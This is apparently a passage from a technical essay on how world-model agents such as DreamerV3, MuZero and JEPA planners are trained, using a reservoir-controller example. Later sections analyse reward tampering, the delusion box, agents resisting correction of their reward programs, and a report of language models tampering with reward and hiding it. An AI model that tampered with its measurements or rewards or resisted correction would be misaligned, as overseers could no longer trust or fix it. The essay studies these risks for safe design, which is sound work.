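Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, describe the third version, DreamerV3. It has a world model, an *actor* (the policy) and a *critic*, which estimates future reward. Leaving out some weights and technical details, the main part of the world model's loss is

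$$-\ln p(o_t \mid z_t) \;-\; \ln p(r_t \mid z_t) \;-\; \ln p(c_t \mid z_t),$$

so the model has to reconstruct the observation $o_t$ from the embedding, and predict the reward $r_t$ and whether the episode continues, $c_t$. Further terms train it to predict each embedding from the previous ones. The actor and critic learn from rollouts that start at recorded moments and run for 16 steps, with the critic's estimate standing in for everything later. Researchers call this *training in imagination*.

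DreamerV3's world model learns to predict reward along with its other targets, but only the actor learns to obtain more of it. In an experiment on 14 tasks, Hafner and colleagues stopped either the reward and value predictions or the reconstruction of observations from shaping the embeddings. Performance depended mostly on reconstruction, so most of the model's usefulness comes from a training signal unrelated to the task.

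In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) present Dreamer 4, an agent that learned the video game Minecraft from 2,541 hours of recorded human play, without playing the game during training. They first trained a network to predict the recorded video from the players' mouse and keyboard actions. They then taught the same network to imitate the players and predict rewards for a given task. Finally, they froze the main network and improved the policy by reinforcement learning inside it. The agent made an iron pickaxe in 29% of hour-long games and found a diamond in 0.7%, which no earlier agent had managed from recordings alone. An agent built on a pretrained vision-language model made the pickaxe in 11%.

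The model needed little labelled data to learn the effects of actions. When the developers supplied the actions for only 100 of the 2,541 hours, its predictions kept 85% of the improvement from full action labels on one measure of image accuracy, and all of it on another. A river model might similarly learn most of its hydrology from old gauge records, and the gate's effects from a much shorter record of when the gate was open.

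However, reconstruction can lead an agent to concentrate on visually rich details that don't matter to the task, according to Zenke Lab's *New paper*, which announces a variant called Dreamer-CDP. *Dreamer-CDP* (2026) predicts embeddings instead of reconstructing pixels. Other variants keep the basic design and change the network. *Encoding Memory in World Models with Test-Time Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares DreamerV3 with two descendants, one based on a Transformer and one on a structured state-space model.

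MuZero drops observations from the loss altogether. For each of five steps into a recorded game, its loss is

$$l^r(u, \hat r) + l^v(y, \hat v) + l^p(\pi^{\text{search}}, \hat p),$$

where $u$ is the reward actually received, $y$ combines later rewards with the search's own estimate of what follows, and $\pi^{\text{search}}$ records how often the search visited each action. The hats mark the model's predictions. In Go, the resulting model was good enough for MuZero to match a search with the true rules, even with ten seconds per move when training searches had taken about a tenth of a second. The same approach continues in *One Model for All Tasks* (2025), where a multi-task agent searches a tree of predicted embeddings in much the same way. *Cost-Driven Representation Learning for Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control* (2026) studies when MuZero-style learning provably works, using the linear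 problems for which the separation principle holds.

Joint-embedding predictive architectures, or JEPAs, predict neither pixels nor rewards. An encoder turns each observation into an embedding, and a predictor learns to forecast the next embedding. The user can then specify a goal with an example, such as a photograph of the reservoir at a safe level. If $z_g$ is the embedding of that photograph, the planner looks for actions that minimise

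$$\mathbb{E}\big[\text{dist}(z_{t+H}, z_g)\big],$$

the expected distance between the goal and the embedding predicted $H$ steps ahead. It carries out the first action and replans. LeCun's objective-driven design uses a model of this kind.

An encoder can make prediction too easy by giving every observation the same embedding. The predictor is then always right, but the planner can learn nothing from it. To prevent this collapse, LeWorldModel, one of the recent systems Zhu describes, trains its encoder to spread the embeddings out so that they follow a bell curve in every direction. Even then, the encoder may keep what is easy to predict and discard something the planner needs.

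### What a reward-trained model can leave out

MuZero's way of training has a theory behind it. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a model with limited capacity should spend it on what the planner will use. Planners of this kind work by looking one step ahead, over and over. If $v$ assigns a value to every state, one step of lookahead under a policy $\pi$ gives

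$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[r(s,a) + \gamma\, v(s')\big],$$

the expected reward now plus the expected value of the next state, where $\gamma$ is a number below one that makes later rewards count for less. This calculation is the *Bellman operator*. Doing it with a model's predictions instead of the real environment gives a second operator, $\tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi$. The model is *value equivalent* to the environment, for a set of policies $\Pi$ and a set of value functions $\mathcal{V}$, if

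$$\tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi v = \mathcal{T}_\pi v \quad \text{for every } \pi \in \Pi \text{ and } v \in \mathcal{V}.$$

A planner that uses only those policies and functions gets the same results with the model as with the real environment, however much the two differ otherwise.

Suppose there are fish below the dam, and each release of water has an even chance of killing them. A state now includes whether the water is high or normal and whether the fish are alive. The reward depends only on floods and shortages, and the fish have no effect on the water, so whether they are alive doesn't change the value of a state. A model in which the fish never die will therefore evaluate every plan correctly.

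We can count how much such a model is free to get wrong. With four states and two actions there are eight combinations, and each needs three probabilities (the fourth follows because they add up to one), which makes 24 numbers. Grimm and colleagues prove that value equivalence leaves at most

$$|S|\,\big(|S||A| - mk\big)$$

of these free, where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, and $m$ and $k$ are the numbers of independent policies and value functions. "Always hold" and "always release" are two independent policies. Value functions that depend only on the water supply two more independent items, so $m = k = 2$ and the formula gives 4 × (8 − 4) = 16. The planner's needs fix eight numbers, all about water. The other 16 are about fish and could be anything.

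If the town later decides to protect the fish, it might add a value of 1 for live fish. The true expected value after a release is then 0.5, but the model gives 1, so the planner would count no risk to the fish from opening the gate. A model that gives states with live and dead fish the same embedding is worse, because nobody can write the new goal in terms of it. The engineers would have to collect data about fish and retrain the model.

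*Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) treats a model's ability to ignore details that don't affect value as an advantage, which it is for a program that only has to win at Go. The model can still represent fish, but training doesn't reward it for doing so. Adding value functions narrows the set of acceptable models, and with enough of them only the true model remains. Training on many varied goals would therefore help, but someone has to think to include a goal that involves fish, or something that depends on them, before training ends.

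Training on observations avoids part of this problem. A Dreamer-style model of the river would have to predict a fish counter's readings whether or not anyone cared about fish. If the river has no fish counter, the model may omit fish just as MuZero's would. Even what the instruments record may have very little weight in the loss.

### Better predictions and better decisions

In 2020, Nathan Lambert and colleagues introduced the name *objective mismatch* for a related difficulty. Engineers train the model to predict well and then use it to make decisions, but good predictions don't ensure good decisions. On an evening when the true chance of heavy rain is 0.2, holding the water has an expected loss of 20 and releasing it has an expected loss of 16. A forecast of 0.15 makes holding look better, with expected losses of 15 for holding and 17 for releasing, while a forecast of 0.4 makes releasing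 look better, with losses of 40 and 12. The first forecast is four times closer to the true chance but leads to the worse decision.

More training data can fix an example like this, but not if the model is too simple to fit everything. Grimm and colleagues prove that the most accurate model in a restricted class, by the usual likelihood measure, may not be value equivalent even when another model in the class is. Engineers who pursue general accuracy can therefore pass over a model that would have given perfect plans.

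An agent can also make good decisions despite having a poor model. In *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained five agents to play Pong, a game of electronic table tennis with scores from −21 to 21. They then froze each agent's trained world model, discarded its policy, and trained a new policy from scratch entirely inside the model. In the real game, switching to the new policy lowered DIAMOND's score from 19.7 to −9.6, Simulus's from 20.8 to −11.6, and STORM's from 18.7 to −21. TWISTER and DreamerV3 also did much worse, although DreamerV3 had only reached −5.5 with its original policy. When the researchers tested four of the agents the same way on 26 Atari games, each agent's new policies scored below the originals in at least 22 games.

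The models had looked fine when their own policies were playing. When an independent policy took over, the ball vanished or changed direction for no reason, and in one model the paddle didn't respond properly to the controls. Chu and colleagues define a world model's value by the quality of the decisions it enables. That definition makes sense for people building agents, but it would have badly misled an overseer who applied it to these models while the original policies were playing.

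One possible explanation is that each model only needs to be accurate in the situations its current policy reaches, because new data corrects it as the policy changes. Lu, Xia and colleagues tested this by freezing the models partway through training while the policies kept learning. DreamerV3 and DIAMOND got worse and TWISTER was affected less, but Simulus didn't get worse and STORM showed no steady trend. Continual correction is therefore only part of the explanation. The main comparison used only one training run per agent, though the gaps are large.

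Another possible cause is that the ball occupies very few pixels, so a model can reconstruct the screen almost perfectly without it. When the researchers retrained the models with an extra loss for errors around the ball, and trained the same kind of policy inside each of them, scores rose by 6 to 12 points for four of the five designs, but the best average was still only −1. The fix also required someone to know in advance that the ball mattered, which weakens the hope that a model trained on observations will contain whatever turns out to be important later.

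### Plans that exploit the model's errors

A planner looks for the plan with the highest predicted value, and some plans score highly only because the model is wrong about them. The tendency to choose such plans is called *model exploitation*. It can happen without any ill intent, and even when the model's errors are random and average out to zero.

Suppose the planner compares 1,000 plans that each have a true value of 0, and the model's errors are independent and normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The plan that looks best will have a predicted value of about 3.2 on average, all of it error. With 10 plans the figure is about 1.5, and with a million it is about 4.9. The more plans the planner compares, the further its chosen plan will tend to fall short of the prediction. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the *optimizer's curse* in 2006.

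Planning is still worthwhile if the plans differ in true value. If their true values also have a standard deviation of 1, the highest-rated of the 1,000 plans has a predicted value of about 4.6 and a true value of about 2.3, which is much better than a plan picked at random. A planner that knew both standard deviations could correct the overestimate by halving its predictions.

Real models usually make larger errors about unfamiliar plans, and this problem is harder to correct. Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 for 900 familiar plans and 3 for 100 unfamiliar ones, and every plan is again worth 0. The best-looking familiar plan has a predicted value of about 1.6 and the best-looking unfamiliar one about 7.5, so the planner will nearly always choose a plan it has little data about.

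*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) reports this pattern of errors in MuZero. The researchers trained 20 to 30 agents on each of three simple tasks, which were balancing a pole, landing a spacecraft and playing the Atari game Breakout. The less likely an agent was to choose a sequence of actions, the worse its model predicted the sequence's value. The researchers then replaced the policy prior with a uniform one, so that the search no longer favoured the policy's preferred actions. This search failed completely in the landing task and Breakout. In the pole-balancing task it worked to some extent, but much less well than a search using the true dynamics.

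He and colleagues had also replaced MuZero's value network with random rollouts to isolate the model's contribution, so a complete MuZero agent would do better than these searches. The results in Go show that a learned model can support deep search in at least one demanding game. In the three simpler tasks, however, the policy prior both saved time and kept the search where the model was accurate.

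### Remedies and their limits

One remedy is to train an *ensemble*, several models that start from different random settings, and average their predictions. If five models have independent errors, averaging reduces the standard deviation of the error from 1 to about 0.45, and the highest-rated of 1,000 worthless plans looks worth 1.4 instead of 3.2. But models trained on the same records tend to share some mistakes. If half of the error variance is common to all five, the highest-rated plan looks worth 2.5, and adding more models could not reduce this below 2.3.

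The planner can also subtract a penalty for uncertainty, often estimated from how much the ensemble's members disagree. In the example with familiar and unfamiliar plans, subtracting one standard deviation isn't enough, because the best unfamiliar plan still scores 4.5 and the best familiar one 1.1. Subtracting three standard deviations reverses the order, with scores of −1.5 and 0.1. However, an unfamiliar plan that was really worth 5 would then typically score −4, and the planner would reject it. A penalty based on disagreement also misses mistakes that all the models share. If none of them has data on an iced-up gate, they may all confidently predict that it will open.

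Another approach is to keep rollouts short, because errors accumulate as a model builds on its own predictions. He and colleagues found that MuZero's value predictions were nearly exact one or two steps ahead and steadily worse after that, even for the agent's own policy. Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, give a bound on the damage. If $\varepsilon_{\text{rew}}$ and $\varepsilon_{\text{dyn}}$ are the model's largest errors about rewards and about next states, then the true and predicted returns of a policy differ by at most

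$$\frac{\varepsilon_{\text{rew}}}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma L_r(1+L_\pi)}{(1-\gamma)\big(1-\gamma L_f(1+L_\pi)\big)}\,\varepsilon_{\text{dyn}}.$$

The constants $L_r$, $L_f$ and $L_\pi$ limit how sharply the reward, the next state and the action can change with their inputs, and the bound requires $\gamma L_f(1+L_\pi)$ to be below one. With $\gamma = 0.9$, $L_r = L_\pi = 1$ and $L_f = 0.5$, the bound multiplies errors about next states by 180. With $\gamma = 0.5$, which makes the agent look about two steps ahead instead of ten, it multiplies them by 4. The bound held in all 525 of the team's numerical tests but was typically about 65 times too large, so it is more useful for identifying what matters than for forecasting. It covers plans that exploit the model because it uses the worst error anywhere, but training measures average errors, and the worst one is usually unknown.

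Timor and colleagues mention a 2019 method, model-based policy optimization, that combines short rollouts with an ensemble. Short rollouts have a drawback for a reservoir, since a controller that looks only two nights ahead can't foresee a summer drought. DreamerV3 and MuZero address this by using a learned value function to estimate rewards beyond the rollout. That function can be wrong too, and a planner can exploit its errors in the same way.

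Generating more rollouts doesn't remove a consistent bias in the rewards. Timor and colleagues prove that if each reward has independent random noise that averages zero, a standard training algorithm still adjusts the policy in the right direction on average, and extra rollouts reduce the noise. But a trained model's errors are mostly consistent. If it underestimates floods after a thaw, it will do so every time the planner uses it.

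As a precaution, Dreamer 4 starts its policy as an imitation of human players and penalizes it during reinforcement learning for moving far from that starting point. The developers also limited which recordings trained the predictions. In the later training phases, half of the recordings showed players completing one of the tasks, but the video-prediction loss used only the other half, a random sample, "to avoid optimistic generations". A model trained mainly on successes might learn to predict success after almost any action, just as a river model trained only on nights when a skilled operator avoided a flood would underestimate the danger.

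Under these conditions, training inside a frozen model improved the policy, whereas it failed badly in the Pong experiments, where the new policies started from scratch. The games and models differ in too many ways to attribute the difference to the precautions alone, but the results fit the finding by He and colleagues that MuZero's learned model is most reliable close to the behaviour it was trained on. Staying close to that behaviour also limits how far the agent can improve on it. DreamerV3 instead lets the agent try its plans in the real environment and uses the resulting data to correct the model. Trying a bad plan does little harm in a video game, but at the reservoir it might cause a flood.

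### How far each family separates beliefs from choices

All three families have a component that predicts the results of actions, so they have at least some separation by module. They differ more in what trains that component.

| Family | What the model learns to predict | How the agent chooses | Role of reward in training the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dreamer | Observations, rewards and embeddings | A policy trained on rollouts | One of several things to predict |
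| MuZero | Rewards, values and its own search results | Tree search at each decision | Determines everything it predicts |
| JEPA planners | Embeddings of future observations | Search for actions that lead towards a goal | None |

DreamerV3 comes close to fully separating the training signals of its world model and its policy. The world model has its own parameters, which are trained only to predict. But DreamerV3 doesn't plan when it makes a decision, so if the town's losses change, the actor needs retraining, even though the river model can stay as it is.

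In Dreamer 4, one network predicts the video, the rewards and the players' actions, so the modules are less distinct. The developers compensated by blocking information about the current task from reaching the predictions. Otherwise the model might learn that telling an agent to find diamonds makes diamonds appear. Imitation and reward prediction shape the shared network for a while, but the final reinforcement learning changes only the small parts that choose actions and estimate values. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap report that training the whole network at that stage brought only small further gains.

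MuZero has a module for predictions, but its training signal barely separates the model from the policy. Its loss measures accuracy and does not favor predictions of high reward. However, everything the model is trained to predict depends on the reward, and the same loss trains the policy prior.

Reward can also affect a model's predictions through the training data. DreamerV3 and MuZero train on data that their own policies collect, so a controller that nearly always releases water before a storm will gather little evidence about what happens when it holds the water back. Giving the model and policy separate parameters and losses doesn't prevent this. Dreamer 4 avoids it by learning from a fixed set of human recordings, although its model depends on what those people chose to do.

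JEPA planners keep the goal out of the training signal most completely, since it enters only when planning begins and the user can change it without retraining anything. Their output is less convenient for people. Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* that a JEPA model gives the decision-maker a predicted embedding, whereas generative models decode theirs into an observation. The user also has to trust that distance between embeddings reflects what matters. Zhu calls an embedding *control sufficient* if an agent using it can do as well as one using the full history. This depends on the objective, so an embedding that is sufficient for preventing floods may still be useless for protecting fish.

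## Training beliefs for accuracy and choices for reward

MuZero's model can leave out the fish because its reward never depends on them. More seriously, reward could teach a model things that are false. Suppose one part of the reservoir controller produces a forecast, another part acts on it, and the same reward trains both. Training keeps changes to the forecaster that raise the reward. Accurate forecasts often raise it, but where an inaccurate forecast earns as much or more, nothing in the training favours accuracy. The forecaster therefore needs its own training signal, such as a penalty for wrong forecasts. On this argument, reward shouldn't be used to train the forecaster at all, because it would sometimes favour forecasts that the penalty discourages.

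### False beliefs that earn reward

The argument depends on inaccurate beliefs being able to earn as much reward as accurate ones. The controller releases water whenever the forecast chance of heavy rain is above one in six. If the true chance is 0.3, forecasts of 0.2 and 0.9 both open the gate and earn the same reward as a forecast of 0.3.

A false forecast can also lead to more reward than a true one. Suppose the controller mistakenly puts the flood loss at 40 instead of 100, so it releases water only when the forecast chance of a flood is above one in three. If the true chance is 0.2, an accurate forecast makes it hold the water, with a real expected loss of 20. A forecast of 0.4 makes it release, with an expected loss of 16. Training the forecaster on reward would therefore teach it to exaggerate, perhaps by doubling its figures. This helps the town until somebody corrects the flood loss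 to 100. After that, when the true chance is 0.1, the forecaster reports 0.2 and the controller releases water it should have kept.

The problem is worse if the engineers compute the reward from the water gauge. If frost makes the gauge stick at a safe reading, forecasts that match the gauge receive more reward than forecasts that match the river's actual level. A controller that could tamper with the gauge could keep it at a safe reading and receive full reward during any flood.

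The natural objection is that floods are real, and a controller with false beliefs about them will sooner or later lose reward. This is right under some conditions. Suppose the stakes vary from evening to evening, so that a needless release costs $c$ and a flood costs $1-c$, with $c$ spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best rule is to release whenever the forecast $q$ exceeds $c$. Averaged over all values of $c$, the loss is

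$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1-q)^2 \ \text{ if heavy rain comes}, \qquad \tfrac{1}{2}q^2 \ \text{ if it doesn't.}$$

That is half the squared error of the forecast, and its expected value is smallest when $q$ equals the true chance. Statisticians call a score with this property a *proper scoring rule*. Reward from real outcomes can therefore serve as an accuracy signal if the stakes vary widely, the rest of the system acts correctly on the forecast, and the controller can't fake the outcome. The town's fixed losses violate the first condition, the mistaken loss table violates the second, and a gauge within the controller's reach violates the third.

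### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) considers an extreme case of distorted measurement, in which an agent can rewrite its own observations before they arrive. The paper calls any mechanism that allows this a *delusion box*. Each action has two parts, an ordinary action on the world and a program $d$ for the box. When the world produces an observation $o$, the agent receives $d(o)$.

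The idealised agents in this thought experiment have unlimited computing power, hold explicit probabilities for the possible environments, and choose the action with the highest expected utility. Their beliefs and goals are already separate, and reward does not influence what they believe.

A reward-seeking agent uses the box anyway. Let the maximum reward be 1 per step, let $\bar r$ be the average reward the agent expects without the box, and let $P$ be the probability it gives to the box's existence. Using the box is worth at least $P$, and leaving it alone is worth at most $P\bar r + (1-P)$. The agent will therefore use the box, at the latest, once

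$$P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

For an agent that expects an average of 0.8, the threshold is about 0.83, and exploration can raise $P$ above that. An agent whose goal is to make its observations meet some condition also uses the box, because faking the right observations is quicker than getting them without it.

Ring and Orseau also consider an agent that gains utility by predicting its next observation correctly. It programs the box to produce an easily predictable sequence and block out the real world, which is harder to predict. Similarly, a controller rewarded for good forecasts could improve its record by jamming the gauge it forecasts. An accuracy signal is therefore safe only if it trains beliefs without influencing actions.

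Of the four learning agents Ring and Orseau compare, only the knowledge-seeking agent avoids constant use of the delusion box. It gets more utility from observations it found improbable, and the output of its own program teaches it nothing about the outside world. Ring and Orseau argue for these results without fully proving them, but their argument about reward is hard to fault. Accurate beliefs don't protect an agent against the delusion box, and an agent that understands how its reward is measured is better able to tamper with the measurement.

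### Utility over a modelled world

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposes changing what the utility function applies to. The agent first infers a model $q$ of its environment from its history $h$ of observations and actions. It then computes utility from the states of that model:

$$u(h) = \sum_z P(z \mid h, q)\, u_q(h, z),$$

where $z$ is a possible history of the model's internal states. The observations are now evidence about the thing the agent values, and no longer the thing itself.

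Hibbard works through an example with three on-off variables. The agent can see two of them and scores a point whenever its action matches the third. The variables follow a fixed pattern that breaks with probability 0.01 at each step. The agent can override both of its observations, but it would then lose track of the pattern and guess the third variable less accurately. Its model predicts this, so it does not override them.

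The same reasoning applies to the reservoir. Suppose a working gauge would show the controller each evening whether holding the water will cause a flood. The controller would then open the gate only when necessary, and its expected loss would be zero. With a bent gauge, it would have only the 0.3 forecast, and its lowest possible expected loss would be 14. A planner that scores the modelled river therefore predicts a loss of 14 from bending the gauge, while one that scores the gauge reading predicts a perfect score.

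Hibbard demonstrates this by examples and doesn't prove it for a broad class of agents. The incentive to keep watching also disappears in a fully deterministic environment, since an agent with a perfect model has nothing left to learn. Moreover, the designers must write the utility function before the agent has learned its model, and hope that their description matches something in it. (The section on goals returns to this problem.)

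*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) makes a more direct criticism. Wireheading means seizing control of one's own reward. The paper accepts that Hibbard's argument holds for utility functions that don't depend on the agent's self-delusion, but it constructs an agent whose utility function does depend on it, and that agent deludes itself. Some utility functions assign high utility to delusion even when they are defined over a model's state.

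The method also needs an accurate model. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard replies that an agent with an inaccurate model will have much simpler failures, like a person who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer. That is a fair reply about ordinary errors, but it doesn't cover a model that reward has trained to make convenient errors.

### Tampering with rewards, inputs and beliefs

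Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse these incentives with *causal influence diagrams*, graphs whose arrows show what can affect what. A small one for the reservoir looks like this:

```
action ──► river level ──► gauge reading ──► reward
   │                            ▲               ▲
   ├──► condition of gauge ─────┘               │
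   │                                            │
   └──► reward program ─────────────────────────┘
```

An agent has an *instrumental goal* to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event would increase its reward. Influencing a variable can be a means to reward only if the variable lies on a path of arrows from an action to the reward. The town wants the controller to earn reward along the top path, which runs through the river. The path through the condition of the gauge allows tampering with the reward's inputs, and the path through the reward program allows tampering with the reward function. A diagram can rule out an incentive but can't show that one exists, because an arrow means only that an influence is possible.

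If the controller can rewrite its reward program so that every night scores a loss of zero, a standard reward-seeking agent will rate the rewrite highly, because it predicts the scores it will receive. To prevent this, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2007 that the agent score its predicted future with its current reward program. The flood that follows the rewrite would then count as a loss of 100, regardless of how the new program would score it, so the agent would gain nothing by the rewrite.

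This remedy requires the agent to apply the current program to predicted states, so an explicit world model is an advantage. According to *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, a blog post by the same team, engineers could probably convert most model-based algorithms fairly easily, but algorithms without a model might be harder.

The remedy still gives the controller an incentive to resist correction. Suppose the engineers plan to lower the flood loss from 100 to 40 after building the embankment. At a 0.3 chance of rain, the updated controller would hold, which the current program scores as an expected loss of 30, compared with 14 for not holding. A controller that foresees this has a reason to stop the engineers from making the change. In the team's grid-world example, the initial program wrongly rewards an agent for collecting rocks when its user wants diamonds. The user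 would correct the program, so an agent that plans for the change avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks.

Everitt and colleagues show that this incentive disappears if the agent plans as if its current program would guide all its later actions. That agent walks past the user, receives the correction and collects diamonds. It also has no incentive to protect its program from accidental damage. The result assumes that the program affects the world only through the agent's actions and that reward depends on the state of the world, not on the program.

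Tampering with inputs is harder to prevent this way. Engineers can run a reward program on an imagined river, but they have no program that predicts how a real gauge responds to everything that might happen to it. Everitt and colleagues therefore adopt Hibbard's approach and feed the agent's beliefs into the reward function. A bent gauge then brings no reward if the agent knows the gauge is bent.

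The case for a separate training signal is strongest when reward is computed from the agent's beliefs. If believing "the river is low" earns reward, and reward also trains the part that forms beliefs, training can produce that belief whatever the river's level, even if no one tampers with the gauge. The beliefs can be used to measure the river's level only if something other than reward keeps them accurate, such as a loss for predicting future observations. A prediction loss works only if some observation would eventually reveal whether the task has succeeded. The reward function must also interpret the beliefs correctly, or the agent can look for belief states that the function misinterprets.

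An agent might also alter its own beliefs, for example by erasing its record of an approaching storm. Everitt and colleagues argue that planners of this kind have no incentive to do so, because they judge each plan with their current model, which predicts a flood whether or not the record is erased. But an agent that considers how its later beliefs will affect its later actions may have an incentive to preserve its current model, even when engineers are trying to correct it.

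These arguments treat the planner and world model as one agent. If we consider the planner alone, the world model is part of its environment, and the planner may well have an incentive to exploit the model's errors. The team considers this a milder problem than the others because it usually makes the whole system ineffective. However, an ineffective controller upstream of a town could still cause a flood.

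Good beliefs can also leave an agent unsure what its reward depends on. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) describes an agent with two hypotheses about its reward. One is that the reward is whatever number someone enters at a keyboard, and the other is that it is how satisfied the agent's operators are. Both may fit all the data so far. Suppose the agent gives the keyboard hypothesis a probability of 0.1, and that if the hypothesis is true, controlling the keyboard would add 0.2 to its reward on each of 1,000 nights. The expected gain from trying to take control is 20, so the agent will try unless the expected loss from a failed attempt is larger. The paper instead proposes an agent that judges each plan by whichever of its plausible models predicts the least reward. If reward depends on operators' satisfaction, taking over the keyboard would earn very little,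 so this agent doesn't try it.

Anthropic reported in 2024 that some language models tampered with their reward, didn't always tell the user, and sometimes tried to hide it.

### Prediction and calibration in language models

Researchers can make a rough before-and-after comparison with language models, because the first stage of training rewards only prediction and later stages reward useful answers. *Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) compared base versions of two model families, Llama 2 and OLMo, with chat versions further trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that people prefer. The comparison used *perplexity*, which is lower when a model gives higher probability to the words that actually come next.

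The chat versions were consistently worse across nine collections of text, including web pages, recent news and scientific papers. They were worse even on records of chats with assistants, the kind of text they had learned to produce. When the researchers trained both versions further on each collection, the chat versions still lagged, so the loss wasn't superficial.

The chat models had become very good at predicting their own text, giving the most likely next token an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with less than 0.7 for the base models. When the researchers drew 100 answers to each of 80 prompts, the most common ten-word sequence for a prompt appeared, on average, in 60% of a chat model's answers. Li, Shi and colleagues suggest that these fixed phrases act as an outline for a long answer. An agent benefits from making its own future predictable, whereas a world model must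 preserve the real uncertainty in its data. The researchers think some trade-off between these goals is unavoidable in a network of fixed size, and propose systems that combine a separate world model with an agent.

Their measurements support a narrower conclusion, because a model can get worse at predicting the next word of a news story without losing information about rivers. The chat models had also gone through supervised training on example answers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reward. Results from two model families are also weak evidence that the trade-off is permanent.

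*Calibration* is closer to what an operator would want to know. A system is calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the statements to which it gives a probability of 0.7 are true. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reprints OpenAI's 2023 measurements of GPT-4, which was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. The paper also explains why pretraining produces good calibration. If a model gives a probability of 0.9 to events that happen only 60% of the time, lowering that probability to 0.6 cuts the average prediction loss from 0.98 to 0.67, so ordinary training tends to make the correction.

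Rewarding only correct answers does not train a model to report its uncertainty accurately. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore scores 0.1 on average, while admitting ignorance scores nothing. The paper also reports that post-training worsens calibration even when accuracy improves, and that RLHF can lead models to shift their confidence towards what the user believes. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites evidence that RLHF also causes overconfidence more directly, because its reward models often favour confident answers whether or not they are correct.

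Factors other than reward could also cause miscalibration. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) found that the base version of Llama 2 was well calibrated on individual wordings of a question, while the chat version was more sensitive to wording, which the paper interprets as overfitting. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) predicts calibration only when a model trained by prediction "knows", before it writes anything, how its answers will be distributed. Reasoning at length before answering can break that condition without any reward. The conversational format also affects confidence, since instruction-tuned models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user.

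The damage is at least partly reversible. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) has a model state its confidence after reasoning, and adds a proper scoring rule for that confidence to the usual reward for correctness. The squared-error rule shows how the two fit together. If an answer has a probability $p$ of being right and the model states a confidence $q$, the expected reward is

$$p - \big[p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2\big].$$

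The best choice of $q$ is $p$, which gives an expected reward of $p^2$. This rises with $p$, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. With a logarithmic score, which has no lower limit, an answer with an even chance of being right would earn about −0.19 on average, less than the 0 earned by a certainly wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero. The paper therefore requires a bounded score. In its experiments, ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration worse, but the combined reward improved it while keeping accuracy high, including on kinds of question outside the training data.

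*CALIBER* (2026) trains a model's confidence both before and after reasoning, with a separate calibration reward for each in addition to the reward for correctness. Its method gave the best trade-off in tests on a seven-billion-parameter model and was among the best-calibrated methods on a 30-billion-parameter model. When the training signal for confidence before reasoning was too weak, the estimates collapsed to a few values early in training and never recovered.

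These results are good evidence that accuracy needs its own training signal. They don't show that reward must never influence beliefs, because the correctness reward and the calibration reward trained the same network. They also concern questions with checkable answers, and a model that accurately estimates how often it gets mathematics right may still be badly wrong about the effects of its actions.

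### The data depend on the policy

As with DreamerV3, a world model that has its own training loss can still depend on the policy for its data. If $\pi$ is the policy that collects them, the model's prediction loss is

$$L_{WM}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(h,a)\sim\pi}\big[\ln p_\theta(o' \mid h, a)\big].$$

An action that the policy never takes has no weight in this average, so the model can believe anything about it without a penalty.

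Some mistaken beliefs then lead to choices that prevent their correction. Suppose that each night the water is held at its highest level, there is a 0.1 probability of damage to an old wall, with a loss of 100, while releasing the water always brings a loss of 15. Holding is better because its expected loss is 10. The controller doesn't know the probability, so it holds the water for four nights and then acts on the frequency of damage it has seen. There is a 34% chance of damage on at least one of those nights. If that happens, the controller estimates the probability at 0.25 or more, releases the water every night, and never gets the evidence that would change its estimate. The opposite mistake doesn't last, because a controller that underestimates the danger keeps holding the water and sees the damage.

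The estimate in this example fits the controller's data perfectly, so a stronger accuracy signal wouldn't help. Ring and Orseau describe an extreme case in which an agent's only aim is to preserve its own code. Once the agent thinks an action is likely enough to briefly delete that code, it never tries the action again. If the action later becomes harmless, the agent won't find out.

Predictions can also change the data directly when people act on them. Bengio and colleagues address this problem with *consequence-invariant training*, in which no update depends on the effects of a deployed prediction. This training doesn't supply evidence about actions nobody has tried. Hibbard's agent acts only to learn for an initial period, and may do so again if its predictions become inaccurate. At the reservoir, learning about the most dangerous gate settings in this way would mean trying them above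 a town.

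## Checking actions against a world model and a safety specification

A good model of the river could predict the effects of dangerous gate settings without anyone having to try them. Guaranteed Safe AI places such a model between an AI system and the world. The system proposes an action, a checking procedure uses the model to work out how likely the action is to cause harm, and the action goes ahead only if that likelihood is low enough. Some supporters call this checkpoint a *gatekeeper*. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and 15 colleagues, defined the approach as a family of designs that share three parts.

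### The parts and the guarantee

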